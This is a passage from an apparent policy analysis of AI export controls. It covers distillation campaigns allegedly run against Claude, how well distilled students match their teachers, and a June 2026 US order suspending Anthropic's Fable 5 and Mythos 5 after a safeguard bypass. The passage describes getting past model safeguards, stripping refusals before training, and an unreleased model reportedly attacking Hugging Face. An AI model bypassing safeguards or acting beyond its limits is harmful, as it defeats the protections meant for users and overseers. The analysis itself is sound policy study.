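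Rules for hosts would not cover anyone who owns enough chips or rents them in a country without such rules. The rules would also become less effective as developers fit the same abilities into smaller models, which Epoch estimates happens within about a year.

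## Whether distillation gets around a control on weights

Distillation gets around a control on weights because the copier needs only the model's answers, not its weights, and the developer sends answers to every customer. The copy is not exact, so how far distillation weakens export controls depends on how much of the original's ability the copier gets, and how soon.

### How answers train another model

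The copier sends prompts to the hosted model (the teacher) and saves the answers. It then trains its own model (the student) to write the same text. If p₁ is the probability that the student gave to the first word of the teacher's answer, p₂ the probability it gave to the second, and so on, training adjusts the student's weights to reduce

−(log p₁ + log p₂ + log p₃ + …).

The sum is zero if the student would have written exactly the same answer as the teacher every time. The student's weights don't end up resembling the teacher's, and the two models can differ in size and architecture.

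Hinton, Vinyals and Dean described distillation in 2015, in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*. They trained a student model on the probabilities that a teacher model assigned to every possible answer. Customers of a hosted model usually see only the words it outputs, so someone trying to copy the model learns less from each answer and needs more answers.

The most valuable text for training a student model is often the reasoning that the teacher model writes before its final answer, because it shows how to work through a problem. American developers now hide most of this reasoning. A copier can also use the teacher to grade the student's own attempts, then train the student to repeat those that score well. A student trained this way can do more than copy the teacher's text.

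The January 2025 rule did not prevent distillation because it did not restrict hosted access. May (2025), in *Beyond Export Controls*, considered controls on closed weights vital but noted that no licensing regime covered distillation.

### What developers and the US government allege

In 2024 Microsoft's security researchers saw people allegedly linked to DeepSeek taking large amounts of data through OpenAI's API, according to Just Security. After DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, the White House's AI adviser, David Sacks, said there was "substantial evidence" that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models.

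In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. When Anthropic released a new model while MiniMax was doing this, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, accuses seven Chinese laboratories and gives much larger numbers.

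| Company | Exchanges alleged in February | Exchanges alleged in September | Accounts mentioned in September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | None | 151 million, May to July | Nearly 5,000 in one of two main groups |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 23 million, May to July | 5,380 in one network |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 12.1 million, 14 days in July | No figure |
| Z.ai | None | 3.4 million, 17 days in June and July | 273 over ten days |
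| Xiaomi | None | 400,000, 20 days in March and April | More than 1,500 |
| MiniMax | 13 million | No figure | No figure |

The September figures add up to about 190 million exchanges, but they are a poor guide to how much text the companies trained on. Anthropic says that Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly forwarded some of their own customers' requests to Claude and passed off the answers as their own models' work. It knows only that Moonshot saved at least some of these exchanges. Z.ai used most of its exchanges to clean up text it had already collected. But the seventh laboratory, SenseTime, bought records of other people's conversations with Claude, which would not appear in a count of its own requests.

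The US government has made the same accusation. In an April memo, the White House described "industrial-scale" campaigns run mainly from China. In September, the NSA, CISA and FBI published a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). The agencies named six companies, called distillation the core of those companies' development strategy, and said the Chinese government probably knew about the campaigns.

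Some details in the advisory cannot be right. The agencies say DeepSeek distilled a list of American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but the list includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025. Their list for Moonshot includes gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model that OpenAI lets anyone build on. These slips are a reason to be careful with the advisory's specifics, though they don't refute its main accusation.

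China's embassy called the April claims "pure slander", PC Gamer reported. In July, the Chinese commerce ministry said that the accusations had no evidence or legal basis and that many American companies had distilled Chinese models, according to *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*, a translation by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). CSET points out that the ministry was denying the practice while arguing that it was widespread in both countries.

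Outsiders can confirm little of this, because the evidence is mostly in the developers' private records. Anthropic says it identified the laboratories in February from internet addresses and details attached to requests, sometimes with help from other companies that had seen the same activity. OpenAI and Google have reported similar campaigns. All three compete with the accused companies, and Anthropic uses the episode to argue for chip controls. Still, their separate reports make it likely that Chinese laboratories collected answers on a large scale. There is far less evidence about how much the answers improved any particular model.

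#### The claims about Kimi K3

On 22 July 2026, six days after Moonshot announced Kimi K3, the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of running a sophisticated internal platform for distilling American models. *Trump tech official accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic* (Chow, 2026) reports that Kratsios named Anthropic's Fable 5 as a target. The agencies repeated the accusation in September, writing that Moonshot had extracted "significant Claude Fable 5 data" to train K3.

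Anthropic's report from the same month does not support this. It describes Moonshot's activity at length without mentioning K3 or Fable, and says that the vast majority of the requests Moonshot forwarded in one ten-day period went to Opus, a different model. The government may have other evidence. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models* (2026) reported in July that there was no evidence that K3 had learned from Mythos, Anthropic's restricted model.

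Researchers interviewed by Shen (2026) in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* also pointed to the lack of evidence, and some credited K3's technical innovations. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, would not confirm that Moonshot had distilled K3, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s Brockman Says Kimi K3 Is ‘Pretty Good,’ Won’t Confirm Distillation*. Uren reports that Dean Ball, also of OpenAI, wrote that distillation could not explain away K3's performance. Ball's statement carries some weight because OpenAI would benefit if people thought K3 was a copy.

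Distillation may be fast enough to improve a Chinese model released soon after an American one. MiniMax allegedly needed only a day to switch to a new Claude model, and a company can add new examples late in training. This weakens the Chinese ministry's argument that Chinese companies release models too soon after American ones for distillation to explain their quality.

OpenAI made its own accusation on 30 September. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* describes an effort to extract its models' hidden reasoning, and the company linked part of that effort to people associated with Moonshot. CyberScoop's *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (2026) notes that OpenAI offered no hard evidence for the link. The earliest activity OpenAI found was in the first week of July, less than two weeks before Moonshot announced K3, so the campaign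 probably contributed little to that model.

Moonshot probably used a lot of text from American models and also did a lot of its own work. Nobody has published a way to tell how much each contributed.

### How much ability carries over

#### Reasoning

The clearest public comparison comes from DeepSeek, which distilled its own model, R1. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes training several smaller models on about 800,000 examples, mostly R1's worked solutions. One was an Alibaba model with 32 billion weights, about a twentieth of R1's size. DeepSeek also took a model of the same size and trained it by reinforcement learning alone, rewarding it for correct answers to practice problems without showing it R1's solutions.

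| Test, percent correct | R1 | Trained on R1's answers | Trained by its own practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2024) | 79.8 | 72.6 | 47.0 |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 65.9 | 57.2 | 40.2 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | 71.5 | 62.1 | 55.0 |

The student came within ten points of its teacher on all three tests. Learning from R1's answers beat practice by almost 26 points in mathematics but only seven in science, perhaps because science questions depend more on facts that a small model hasn't stored. Size also mattered, since DeepSeek's smallest student, with 1.5 billion weights, scored 28.9 percent in mathematics.

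A rival copying a closed American model would usually do worse than DeepSeek did when it distilled R1, even with the same number of answers, because DeepSeek could use all of R1's reasoning and the rival usually couldn't see all of the closed model's.

A student may need few examples. In *s1*, Muennighoff and colleagues (2025) trained another 32-billion-weight Alibaba model on 1,000 questions with reasoning from Google's Gemini. The model solved eight of the 30 problems on the same mathematics test before this training and 15 afterwards, or 17 when made to think for longer. Gemini solved 18. With only 30 problems, the scores are rough. The researchers think the model already had most of the ability from its original training, and that the examples mainly taught it to use that ability.

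#### Long tasks and unfamiliar ones

Agent tasks are harder to learn from another model's answers, because a model has to choose a long series of actions and recover from its own mistakes. In *SWE-smith*, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 32 billion weights on about 5,000 records of AI agents, mainly Claude 3.7 Sonnet, fixing software. Their model solved 40 percent of the real software bugs in the SWE-bench Verified test. Anthropic had reported 62 percent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a different setup.

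Most of those problems would take an experienced programmer less than an hour. By late 2026 leading models were completing tasks that take a person a day or more, and these results provide little evidence of how well distillation transfers such abilities.

Researchers used to think that distillation transferred mostly style. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande and colleagues (2023) trained open models on ChatGPT's answers. Human raters found about 70 percent of these models' answers as good as ChatGPT's or better, but the models had barely improved on tasks that the training examples did not cover.

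Anthropic now claims nearly the opposite, writing in its September report that a distilled model can gain dangerous abilities in biology or hacking even when the collected exchanges contain little about those subjects, because general reasoning helps with almost everything. This is compatible with the 2023 result, since Gudibande and colleagues worked with short answers from a model that did not write out long reasoning. The claim matters a great deal for misuse, but outsiders cannot judge it because the company published no experimental design or numbers.

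Distillation can pass on habits unintentionally. Dang, Xie and Younis gave a teacher agent a strong tendency to delete files, then trained a student only on the teacher's records of safe, unrelated tasks, with every word about deletion removed. Nexairi Mentis' *What is model distillation and why does it matter for AI safety?* reports that the student deleted files 100 percent of the time, against 5 percent for a comparison model. This result concerns behavior and does not show that skills spread in the same way. *Subliminal Learning* (Cloud and colleagues, 2025) found that this kind of hidden transfer failed when teacher and student had different base models, as they would if a Chinese laboratory distilled Claude into its own model.

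Safeguards are much less likely to carry over to the distilled model. Developers run some of them as separate programs that check requests, so training on the original model's answers doesn't copy them. Someone distilling the model can also remove every refusal from the answers before training.

#### Hacking

Z.ai's alleged distillation campaign before it released GLM-5.3 shows that safeguards can limit what a company can copy from a model. According to Anthropic, Z.ai first tried to copy hacking skills from Fable, but Fable's safeguards spoiled the results. Its employees then switched to the older Opus 4.6 and another American company's leading model because they thought those models had weaker safeguards. Z.ai used the other company's model as the main teacher and Opus mostly to grade the answers.

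A refusal can stop a user from misusing a model and also keep an example out of a rival's training data. But the rival can distill whichever strong model has the weakest safeguards, so one careful developer gains little if its competitors are lax. Racing makes this worse because strict safeguards also annoy paying customers.

This might help explain why K3 was much weaker at writing exploits than in general use. Moonshot may also have put less effort into K3's hacking ability.

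### What the copier still needs

Training on collected answers takes little computing power by the standards of leading models. Suppose Alibaba's 151 million exchanges contained 2,000 words or parts of words each, about 3 × 10^11 in total, and Alibaba used all of them once to train a model with a trillion weights. By the 6ND formula from the 2025 rule, this would take

6 × 10^12 × 3 × 10^11 = 1.8 × 10^24 operations,

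less than 2 percent of the rule's threshold. Muennighoff and colleagues' much smaller training run took 26 minutes on 16 Nvidia H100 chips.

Most of the expense of distillation is in the base model that the student starts from. A weak base model cannot make full use of a strong teacher's answers, and a company that builds its own base model has to train it on trillions of words. Anthropic argues that distilling at scale therefore requires advanced chips, and that distillation strengthens the case for restricting them. This is partly right. The American developer's chips generate the teacher's answers, but the copier needs many chips of its own to build a strong student, train it through practice and serve customers. A copier content with a smaller model can start from open weights and needs far fewer chips.

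The copier also needs engineers who can choose useful prompts, throw out bad answers and build practice tasks that a computer can grade. Anthropic alleges that Claude has been used for some of this work too, by Alibaba to help build training environments and by SenseTime to write the distillation software.

Terrorist groups and criminal gangs that cannot distill a model themselves can wait for a company to do it and publish the weights, and Anthropic warns that open release multiplies the danger. Distillation may therefore be part of the reason open models lag closed ones by so little. If developers could stop it, the lag might grow, and controls on weights would delay these groups for longer too.

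### Limits, checks and penalties

Developers can make their models' answers less useful for training. Claude now shows a summary of its reasoning instead of the full text, and Anthropic has made it harder to extract the rest from newer models. The three security agencies also want developers to alter responses subtly when they suspect distillation. An honest customer whose heavy use looked suspicious could then get worse answers and might never find out why.

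Limits like these make copying harder but have not stopped it. OpenAI says the people behind the July campaign obtained hidden reasoning without breaking its encryption or entering its databases. Developers also cannot hide final answers, working code or finished reports, because customers pay for them.

Identity checks address fraudulent accounts more directly. Anthropic can require users to prove who they are when it sees signs of resale or of access from a country it does not serve, such as China. It could require this of everyone, but that would put off ordinary customers. In Senate testimony, Toner (2026) described a trade-off between preventing misuse and keeping products easy to access. Checks on new accounts also do not prevent a legitimate customer from selling saved conversations.

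Sharing information among companies would help, because someone banned by one company for copying its model can move to another. Anthropic shares technical warning signs with other laboratories, cloud providers and the authorities, and the agencies recommend that the whole industry do more of this.

Legal penalties work best against people within reach of American courts. In 2024 the Justice Department indicted a former Google engineer for stealing AI trade secrets (Axios, *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets*, 2026). A laboratory in Beijing that breaks a company's terms of service has less to fear from them, and sanctions would not remove what its model had already learned.

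In the April memo, Kratsios argued that distilled models' abilities might not hold up as developers get better at blocking distillation. A laboratory that depended on answers from American models would struggle to keep up if it lost access to them. But it would still have the models it had already trained, and could meanwhile work on becoming less dependent.

### Models that stay inside the company

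A developer can prevent distillation through a public service by keeping the model off that service. Anthropic says it has seen no distillation attempts against Mythos Preview or Mythos 5, which are not open to the general public. Selected partners can use these models and could still try to distill them, but a company can watch a few known partners much more closely than millions of customers.

This has become more important as the gap between internal and public models has widened. In November 2026, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that Anthropic and OpenAI hold models far more powerful than the ones they sell. Staff are debating whether to keep future leading models for internal use only.

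Withholding a model makes the security of its weights matter more. Suppose a rival could steal a model's weights six months after the developer finishes training it, could distill it four months after its public release, and has no quicker route. If the developer releases the model immediately, the rival can distill most of its abilities by month 4, so preventing theft gains almost nothing. If the developer keeps the model internal for ten months, the rival can't distill it until month 14, so preventing theft at month 6 gains eight months.

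An export license requirement would provide little of that protection if the developer kept every copy in the United States, which is easier when it uses the model only internally. The domestic security standards that Heim wanted would then provide more of it.

Some of a withheld model's ability can still get out through the developer's own products. Companies routinely distill their large models into smaller, cheaper ones for customers. If OpenAI trained a public model on the answers of a secret one, a rival could distill the public model and get some of the secret one's abilities. The developer would have to withhold any models trained on the secret one's answers too, or accept that the control would delay rivals for less time.

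Keeping a model secret also means that the developer gives up revenue while competitors keep selling, and that defenders outside the company cannot use the model to find flaws in their own systems. The model may not stay contained either. One of the OpenAI models that attacked Hugging Face in July was unreleased, according to Uren. Anthropic told Axios that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

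## The June 2026 order against Anthropic's hosted models

In June 2026 the US government used export law to stop foreigners from using two Anthropic models over the internet. BIS never enforced the 2025 control on weights, so this order is the best evidence of what happens when a government applies an export control to a leading AI model.

### From release to withdrawal

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that they are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5 was available to the public and had strong safeguards against helping with cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave access only to a few partners in Project Glasswing, its defensive security program.

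Researchers at Amazon then found a way around Fable 5's safeguards that led the model to identify software vulnerabilities. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, but is also a competitor. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, passed the findings to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. The government acted after about 24 hours of hurried discussions.

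At 5:21 p.m. Eastern Time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received an "is informed" letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. News Times (2026), in a reprint of a Bloomberg story, quotes the letter's main sentence, which required Anthropic "until further notice" to have a license to send either model to any country or provide it to any "foreign person" anywhere. The order also covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees.

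The letter was a sharp change in policy. Ten days earlier, President Trump had signed an executive order that set up a voluntary framework for testing leading models before release and expressly disclaimed mandatory licensing.

Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it turned off both models for everyone, including Americans. A script that sent Fable 5 a greeting every minute stopped getting answers at 9:59 p.m., four hours and 38 minutes after the letter arrived. Willison (2026) recorded the cutoff in *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*, a blog post with the same title as Anthropic's announcement.

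Lutnick sent a second letter on 26 June. Fortune (2026) reports that it cited "significant progress" on the risks and let Anthropic release Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners". The exemption also covered those partners' foreign employees and Anthropic's own, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), but it did not mention Fable 5. Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, therefore became available again first. Restoring Mythos 5 first made some sense because Anthropic knew who its Mythos partners were but not who most of its Fable users were. It made less sense for Anthropic's foreign engineers, who could now work on Mythos 5 but formally still needed a license for Fable 5, the same model with more safeguards.

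Meanwhile, Anthropic trained a new classifier for Fable 5. A classifier is a smaller AI system that monitors conversations and blocks requests or answers that look dangerous. Anthropic says the new one blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 percent of the time. Researchers at CAISI, the government's AI testing center, tested it. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks government measures, lists the order as revoked on 30 June, after 18 days. Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide the next day.

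As of 30 June, Anthropic had restored Mythos 5 only for a set of American organizations and was still working with the government on access for its other partners. The government evidently kept some influence over who could use the model after it withdrew the order. It may not always need an order to have that influence. On 26 June, another developer limited a new release to a small group of partners because the government had asked it to.

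### Two accounts of the danger

The official reason in the letter was a fear that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy the models, according to a Reuters story in Dawn, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). The letter contained no details of how this might happen.

*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) summarizes a fuller public explanation from David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser. Sacks said that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had shown how to get past Fable 5's safeguards, and that this made a "cyber weapon" operable. By his account, the administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, Anthropic refused, and the order was a last resort against a company that put its product ahead of safety.

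Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) describes a much smaller problem. The company said the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass. Anthropic had also reviewed a demonstration of the technique and a report that it believed was the basis for the order. It said the technique had turned up a few minor, already known flaws, which other public models could find without any bypass. Anthropic argued that perfect safeguards are probably impossible at present, so recalling models over findings like this one would stop nearly all new releases across the industry.

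Two weeks later Anthropic published the results of its own tests. Three less capable models, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities as Fable 5. In one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, a detail missing from Anthropic's first statement. All eight other models Anthropic tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration.

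If these results are right, the order only denied attackers what they could get elsewhere. But officials may have had a broader concern. Mayer Brown, relying on press reports, describes the concern as access to the model's unrestricted hacking abilities, including finding unknown flaws. A method that works on easy flaws might work on serious ones after some refinement. Anthropic says the technique never exposed such abilities.

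The government published no evidence for its view. CAISI was the obvious body to settle the dispute, but Krikorian writes in *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* that the administration told it to stop publishing while the order was being carried out. Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers agreed that both the old and the new safeguards were extraordinarily strong. Their agreement would strongly support the company's position, since CAISI is part of the department that issued the order, but the public has no confirmation of it beyond Anthropic's report.

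The two sides' accounts can both be true, although Krikorian, the chief technology officer of the software organization Mozilla, thinks they cannot. Anthropic may well have refused to withdraw Fable 5 because it thought the evidence was thin, while officials who took the evidence seriously saw the refusal as reckless.

Politics may also have played a part. In March the Pentagon had labeled Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company sought limits on how its models could be used. Axios' *Scoop* (2026), published the day Lutnick sent the June order, noted that the government now treated Anthropic's models as too dangerous for either itself or foreigners to use. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the order. The government reportedly had no plans to control other companies' models with similar hacking abilities, which is easier to explain if the problem was the bypass and Anthropic's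 response to it than if it was the abilities themselves.

Lutnick's public explanation for lifting the controls did not clear this up. He wrote on X that the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests (Bove, 2026).

### Whether export law covered the order

Lutnick cited two legal provisions, one that lets Commerce act quickly on new technology and another that lets it act against foreign military intelligence. Lawyers doubted that either covered the order, mainly because it was unclear whether Anthropic had been exporting anything.

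#### The two provisions

Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 authorizes Commerce to set interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies that are essential to national security. In a letter of 18 June, members of the House asked whether Commerce had completed the interagency and public notice process that the Act requires before treating the models as an emerging technology and, if not, what entitled it to skip that process (Office of Representative Liccardo, 2026). Anthropic had released the models only three days before the order, which left no time for public notice specific to them.

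The other provision, section 744.22 of the EAR, lets BIS tell a company that it needs a license when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave Commerce some factual basis for seeing such a risk. But Lutnick used the provision to require a license for every foreign person in the world, including those with no connection to the listed countries, and the firm knows of no precedent for that.

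The government could defend the order's breadth by arguing that spies would hide their identities. Chinese AI laboratories have allegedly used thousands of fraudulent accounts to access Claude, and an intelligence service could open an account through a front company in Canada. An order limited to China would also have changed little, because Anthropic already refused to serve customers there. But an intelligence service could just as easily use an American front company, and the order did not require a license for Americans.

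The government's licensing power under both provisions also depends on whether the thing in question is an item that the law covers and whether the company is exporting it.

#### What the item was

The 2025 rule listed model weights as a controlled technology under entry 4E091, which was still formally on the control list when Lutnick sent his letter. The letter named the models themselves instead of using that entry. Mayer Brown believes this was the first time Commerce had treated a whole AI model as controlled technology.

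The difference matters because the EAR define technology, roughly, as information required to develop, produce or use some other item. Blueprints for a missile engine are technology because someone needs them to build the engine. If Fable 5 is technology, there should be some other item it is required for, but the letter did not identify one. The definition does mention "models", but that wording dates from 1996 or earlier, so it could not have referred to models like Claude.

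Harvard Law Review suggests that Anthropic could also have relied on the exclusion for published technology and software, since Fable 5 was widely available. This argument looks weaker, because the exclusion covers material that people can share without restriction, and Anthropic's customers received nothing they could share except the model's answers.

#### Whether an answer is an export

Suppose a user in Toronto sends a question to Fable 5 on a server in Virginia. The server runs the model and sends back a few paragraphs of text, while the weights, architecture and source code stay in Virginia. If the government says that Anthropic has exported the model, it has to explain how the model got to Toronto. Phillips-Robins (2026) makes this objection in *Why Commerce’s Anthropic export letter may be legally flawed*, writing that there was no "export" to restrict.

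For foreign users inside the United States, Commerce had to rely on the deemed export rule, which applies only if a user's access counts as a release. BIS's 2016 explanation of "release" suggests that it does not. The rule also excludes object code, the form of a program that computers run and people cannot easily read. Harvard Law Review compares object code to a model's answers. An engineer can sometimes reconstruct source code from object code, slowly and imperfectly, yet handing over object code is not a deemed export. By the same reasoning, it would be odd to treat a model's answers as a release of the model just because a rival could train an imitation on a great many of them.

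Distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on another model's answers, is nevertheless the best argument for Commerce's position. The copy can gain much of the original's ability, and Anthropic has repeatedly complained about this. If the law is meant to keep capabilities from adversaries, controlling the weights but not the answers may seem artificial. Distillation, though, requires many thousands of answers and produces different weights. The argument might justify limits on customers who collect answers in bulk, but it does not show that Anthropic exports its model each time it answers an ordinary request.

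Another theory avoids the problem by treating the model's answers, rather than the model, as the technology. Rozenshtein suggests that an answer could count if it contained information necessary to develop or use an item the EAR already control, such as equipment or software for cyberattacks. Anthropic clearly releases the model's answers to users. However, the letter did not mention particular answers or the controlled items they might help with. A ban on all access would also restrict answers the model has not written yet, most of which would be harmless.

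#### BIS's advice on cloud software

BIS had issued three advisory opinions on cloud computing before the order. Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026) explains what each concluded.

In 2009 BIS considered whether a company that rents out computing power would be the exporter if a customer used its machines to create controlled technology and then downloaded it abroad. BIS decided that the exporter was the customer, not the company.

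In 2011 it considered whether the same kind of company needed deemed export licenses for foreign IT staff who might be able to see customers' controlled data. It concluded that the company did not, because the company was not the exporter of that data.

The 2014 opinion is the closest to Anthropic's situation. It concerned a company that ran software on its own servers and let customers use it over the internet. BIS concluded that there was "no export of software" as long as customers did not download it. Latham & Watkins credits this opinion with letting the online software industry grow without having to treat each customer's visit as a possible export.

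The opinions do not fit hosted AI perfectly. The 2009 opinion assumes that the customer creates the technology, but Anthropic's model writes the answer. The 2011 opinion concerns customers' data, so it would not help a foreign engineer who works with Anthropic's weights. The 2014 opinion settles that the software has not left the country but leaves the status of its output open to argument. BIS also wrote all three for particular facts, not as general rules. Still, they remain on its website, companies have relied on them for years, and Lutnick's letter departed from them without withdrawing them.

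#### The Remote Access Security Act

Congress has been considering a bill that would give BIS the power it seemed to be using. The House passed a first version in September 2024, but it stalled in the Senate. Representative Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, reintroduced it in April 2025, and the House passed it 369 to 22 on 12 January 2026. The bill then went to the Senate Banking Committee, where PolicySoup's *H.R. 2683 (119th) Passage Likelihood* still listed it in August 2026.

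The U.S. House of Representatives' *Remote Access Security Act* would add "remote access" to the activities, such as exports, that BIS can license. The bill defines remote access as a foreign person's use of a controlled item over a network from somewhere other than the item's location. The commerce secretary would first have to determine that the use could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy.

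Under this definition, the user in Toronto would be accessing the model remotely, and so would a Canadian in San Francisco if the server was in Virginia. The government would no longer need to show that the model had gone anywhere. It might still have to explain why a whole model counts as an item, but that would be easier because US export jurisdiction extends to almost everything located in the United States.

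The bill would also require Commerce to keep two congressional committees informed of planned regulations on remote access, including the risk they address and their likely economic effects. It would not give the committees a veto. The reporting requirement mentions only regulations, so a future secretary might argue that it does not cover an "is informed" letter to a single company.

The bill's sponsors were mainly thinking of Chinese companies that rent advanced chips in foreign data centers. Senator Dave McCormick, who introduced the Senate version, said that BIS "has no authority to require a license" for such access. Critics of the June order argued that if BIS needed a new law to control remote use of a chip, it presumably needed one to control remote use of a model. The inference is reasonable but not conclusive, because Congress sometimes passes laws to confirm powers that an agency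 may already have. IAPS's policy brief *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* describes the bill as clarifying BIS's authority.

The Senate version contains more hints about AI models, such as its mention of remote access for training models that could help with weapons of mass destruction or carry out offensive cyber operations. But that involves training a model on someone else's chips, which a person who asks Fable 5 a question isn't doing. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) reported in May that industry groups and foreign governments were wary of giving BIS such sweeping power over a cross-border service.

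BIS has since found a way to limit remote use of chips without the bill. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the November rule requires a license to supply advanced chips when the supplier knows a data center will use them to provide significant computing power to certain companies, such as those based in China. BIS controls the shipment of the chips, which is plainly an export, and bases the license requirement on who will use them later. It could not use this approach for a model that never leaves Anthropic's servers.

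#### The lawsuit that ended without a ruling

Legion LegalTech, an American company with employees in Canada, sued the government in Washington on 23 June. It had built its platform on Fable 5, and MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5* (2026) reports that it claimed a contractual right to use the model. It asked the court to throw out the order and signaled that it would also seek an injunction against enforcement, according to The Next Web (2026).

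Legion argued that no statute authorized the order. It invoked the major questions doctrine, under which courts expect Congress to clearly authorize any agency power of great economic or political importance. The doctrine had been central to a case in February in which the Supreme Court struck down Trump's emergency tariffs.

Legion also attacked a fallback the government might have used, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act. The Treasury Department runs sanctions under that law, and its sanctions on Russia already cover some cloud services. But the law's Berman Amendment exempts "informational materials", which arguably include a model's answers. A separate emergency order on information technology would not have helped much either, because it was designed to keep foreign technology out of the United States.

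The court never ruled on any of this. *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, a note from Legion's own lawyers at Spencer Fane, confirms that Legion dropped the case after Anthropic restored access. The order's legal basis looks weak under the existing rules, especially for ordinary users. But no judge has said so, and BIS could send a similar letter to another developer at any time. That developer would have to obey at once and challenge the order afterwards. An order that lasts 18 days may well end before a court can decide whether it is legal.

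### Weights, outputs and access

The legal dispute mixes up three things that a government might control, and the choice between them determines who feels the effects.

| What the government controls | Whom it reaches | Whom it misses | What the developer has to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Foreign staff who handle the model, and foreign companies that would hold a copy | Ordinary users | Restrict who can handle copies |
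| Outputs | Foreign users who ask for controlled information | Anyone who gets past the filters | Recognize and block controlled answers |
| Access | Every foreign user, whatever the purpose | Foreigners who pass as American | Check every user's nationality |

Weights are the easiest of the three to fit into export law, because they are the technology itself. But for a hosted model, a control on weights has no effect on customers. Rozenshtein points out that it would mainly affect the developer's own foreign employees, possibly including the researchers best able to fix the problem that worried the government. Over time, it could also make recruiting abroad much harder for American companies.

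The 2025 rule avoided this by exempting most permanent employees. Lutnick's first letter had no such exemption, so for two weeks Anthropic had to respond to a security complaint about its newest model while many of its engineers could not legally work with the model. He corrected this for Mythos 5 in the second letter, which suggests the government had noticed the problem.

A control on weights can also allow encrypted copies abroad. Since 2016, BIS has not treated sending unclassified technology overseas with end-to-end encryption as an export, provided that the sender meets certain technical standards and does not store the technology in an embargoed country. The export happens when someone abroad, or a foreigner in the United States, gets the key. A developer could therefore probably keep an encrypted backup in Ireland without a license. If the weights required a license for Ireland, the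 developer would need one to give Irish engineers the means to run them.

Controlling outputs comes closest to addressing the actual danger, because it can distinguish a foreigner's request for a working cyberattack, which may be a threat, from a harmless request for help with a spreadsheet. But licensing suits transactions that a company can plan. An exporter of physical goods knows what it is shipping before it applies for a license, whereas a model writes its answer in seconds and nobody knows beforehand what it will contain. In practice, a control on outputs would require the developer to block certain kinds of answer.

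According to Anthropic, Fable 5's classifiers block clearly dangerous requests and also ambiguous ones, such as a request to find flaws in a program, which could come from an attacker or a defender. They also block a "safety margin" of requests that are probably harmless. With a wide margin, someone who gets slightly past the filter still gets nothing dangerous, but many honest programmers get refusals. Anthropic made the margin wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model, and the classifier it added in June blocks still more harmless requests during routine coding.

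An output control would also be hard to confine to one company. If the answers in Amazon's report were controlled technology, so were the same answers from GPT-5.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5.

Controlling access is the bluntest choice. It requires no judgment about what is dangerous, but the developer has to know who every user is. An internet address shows roughly where a user is but does not show their citizenship. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* explains why business customers make this harder. If an American bank has built Fable 5 into its programming tools, for example, Anthropic sees requests from the bank's account and cannot tell which ones came from an Indian contractor. Automated agents also send some requests without a person typing them.

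Even good identity checks would miss many foreign persons. Suppose a service has 100 million users, 40 million of them foreign persons, and its checks identify 99 percent of those 40 million. The checks would miss 400,000 people, and serving any of them could put the company in breach of the order.

Because all three are export controls, they also do not stop Americans from misusing a model at home. If Anthropic had been able to sort its users perfectly on 12 June, a Norwegian hospital would have lost access to Fable 5, while an American criminal would have kept it with the same safeguards as before. The order protected against domestic misuse only because Anthropic could not carry it out as written.

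The dispute ended with something close to a control on outputs. Anthropic blocked one more kind of behavior for every user, American or foreign, and the government stopped requiring licenses.

### What the order achieved

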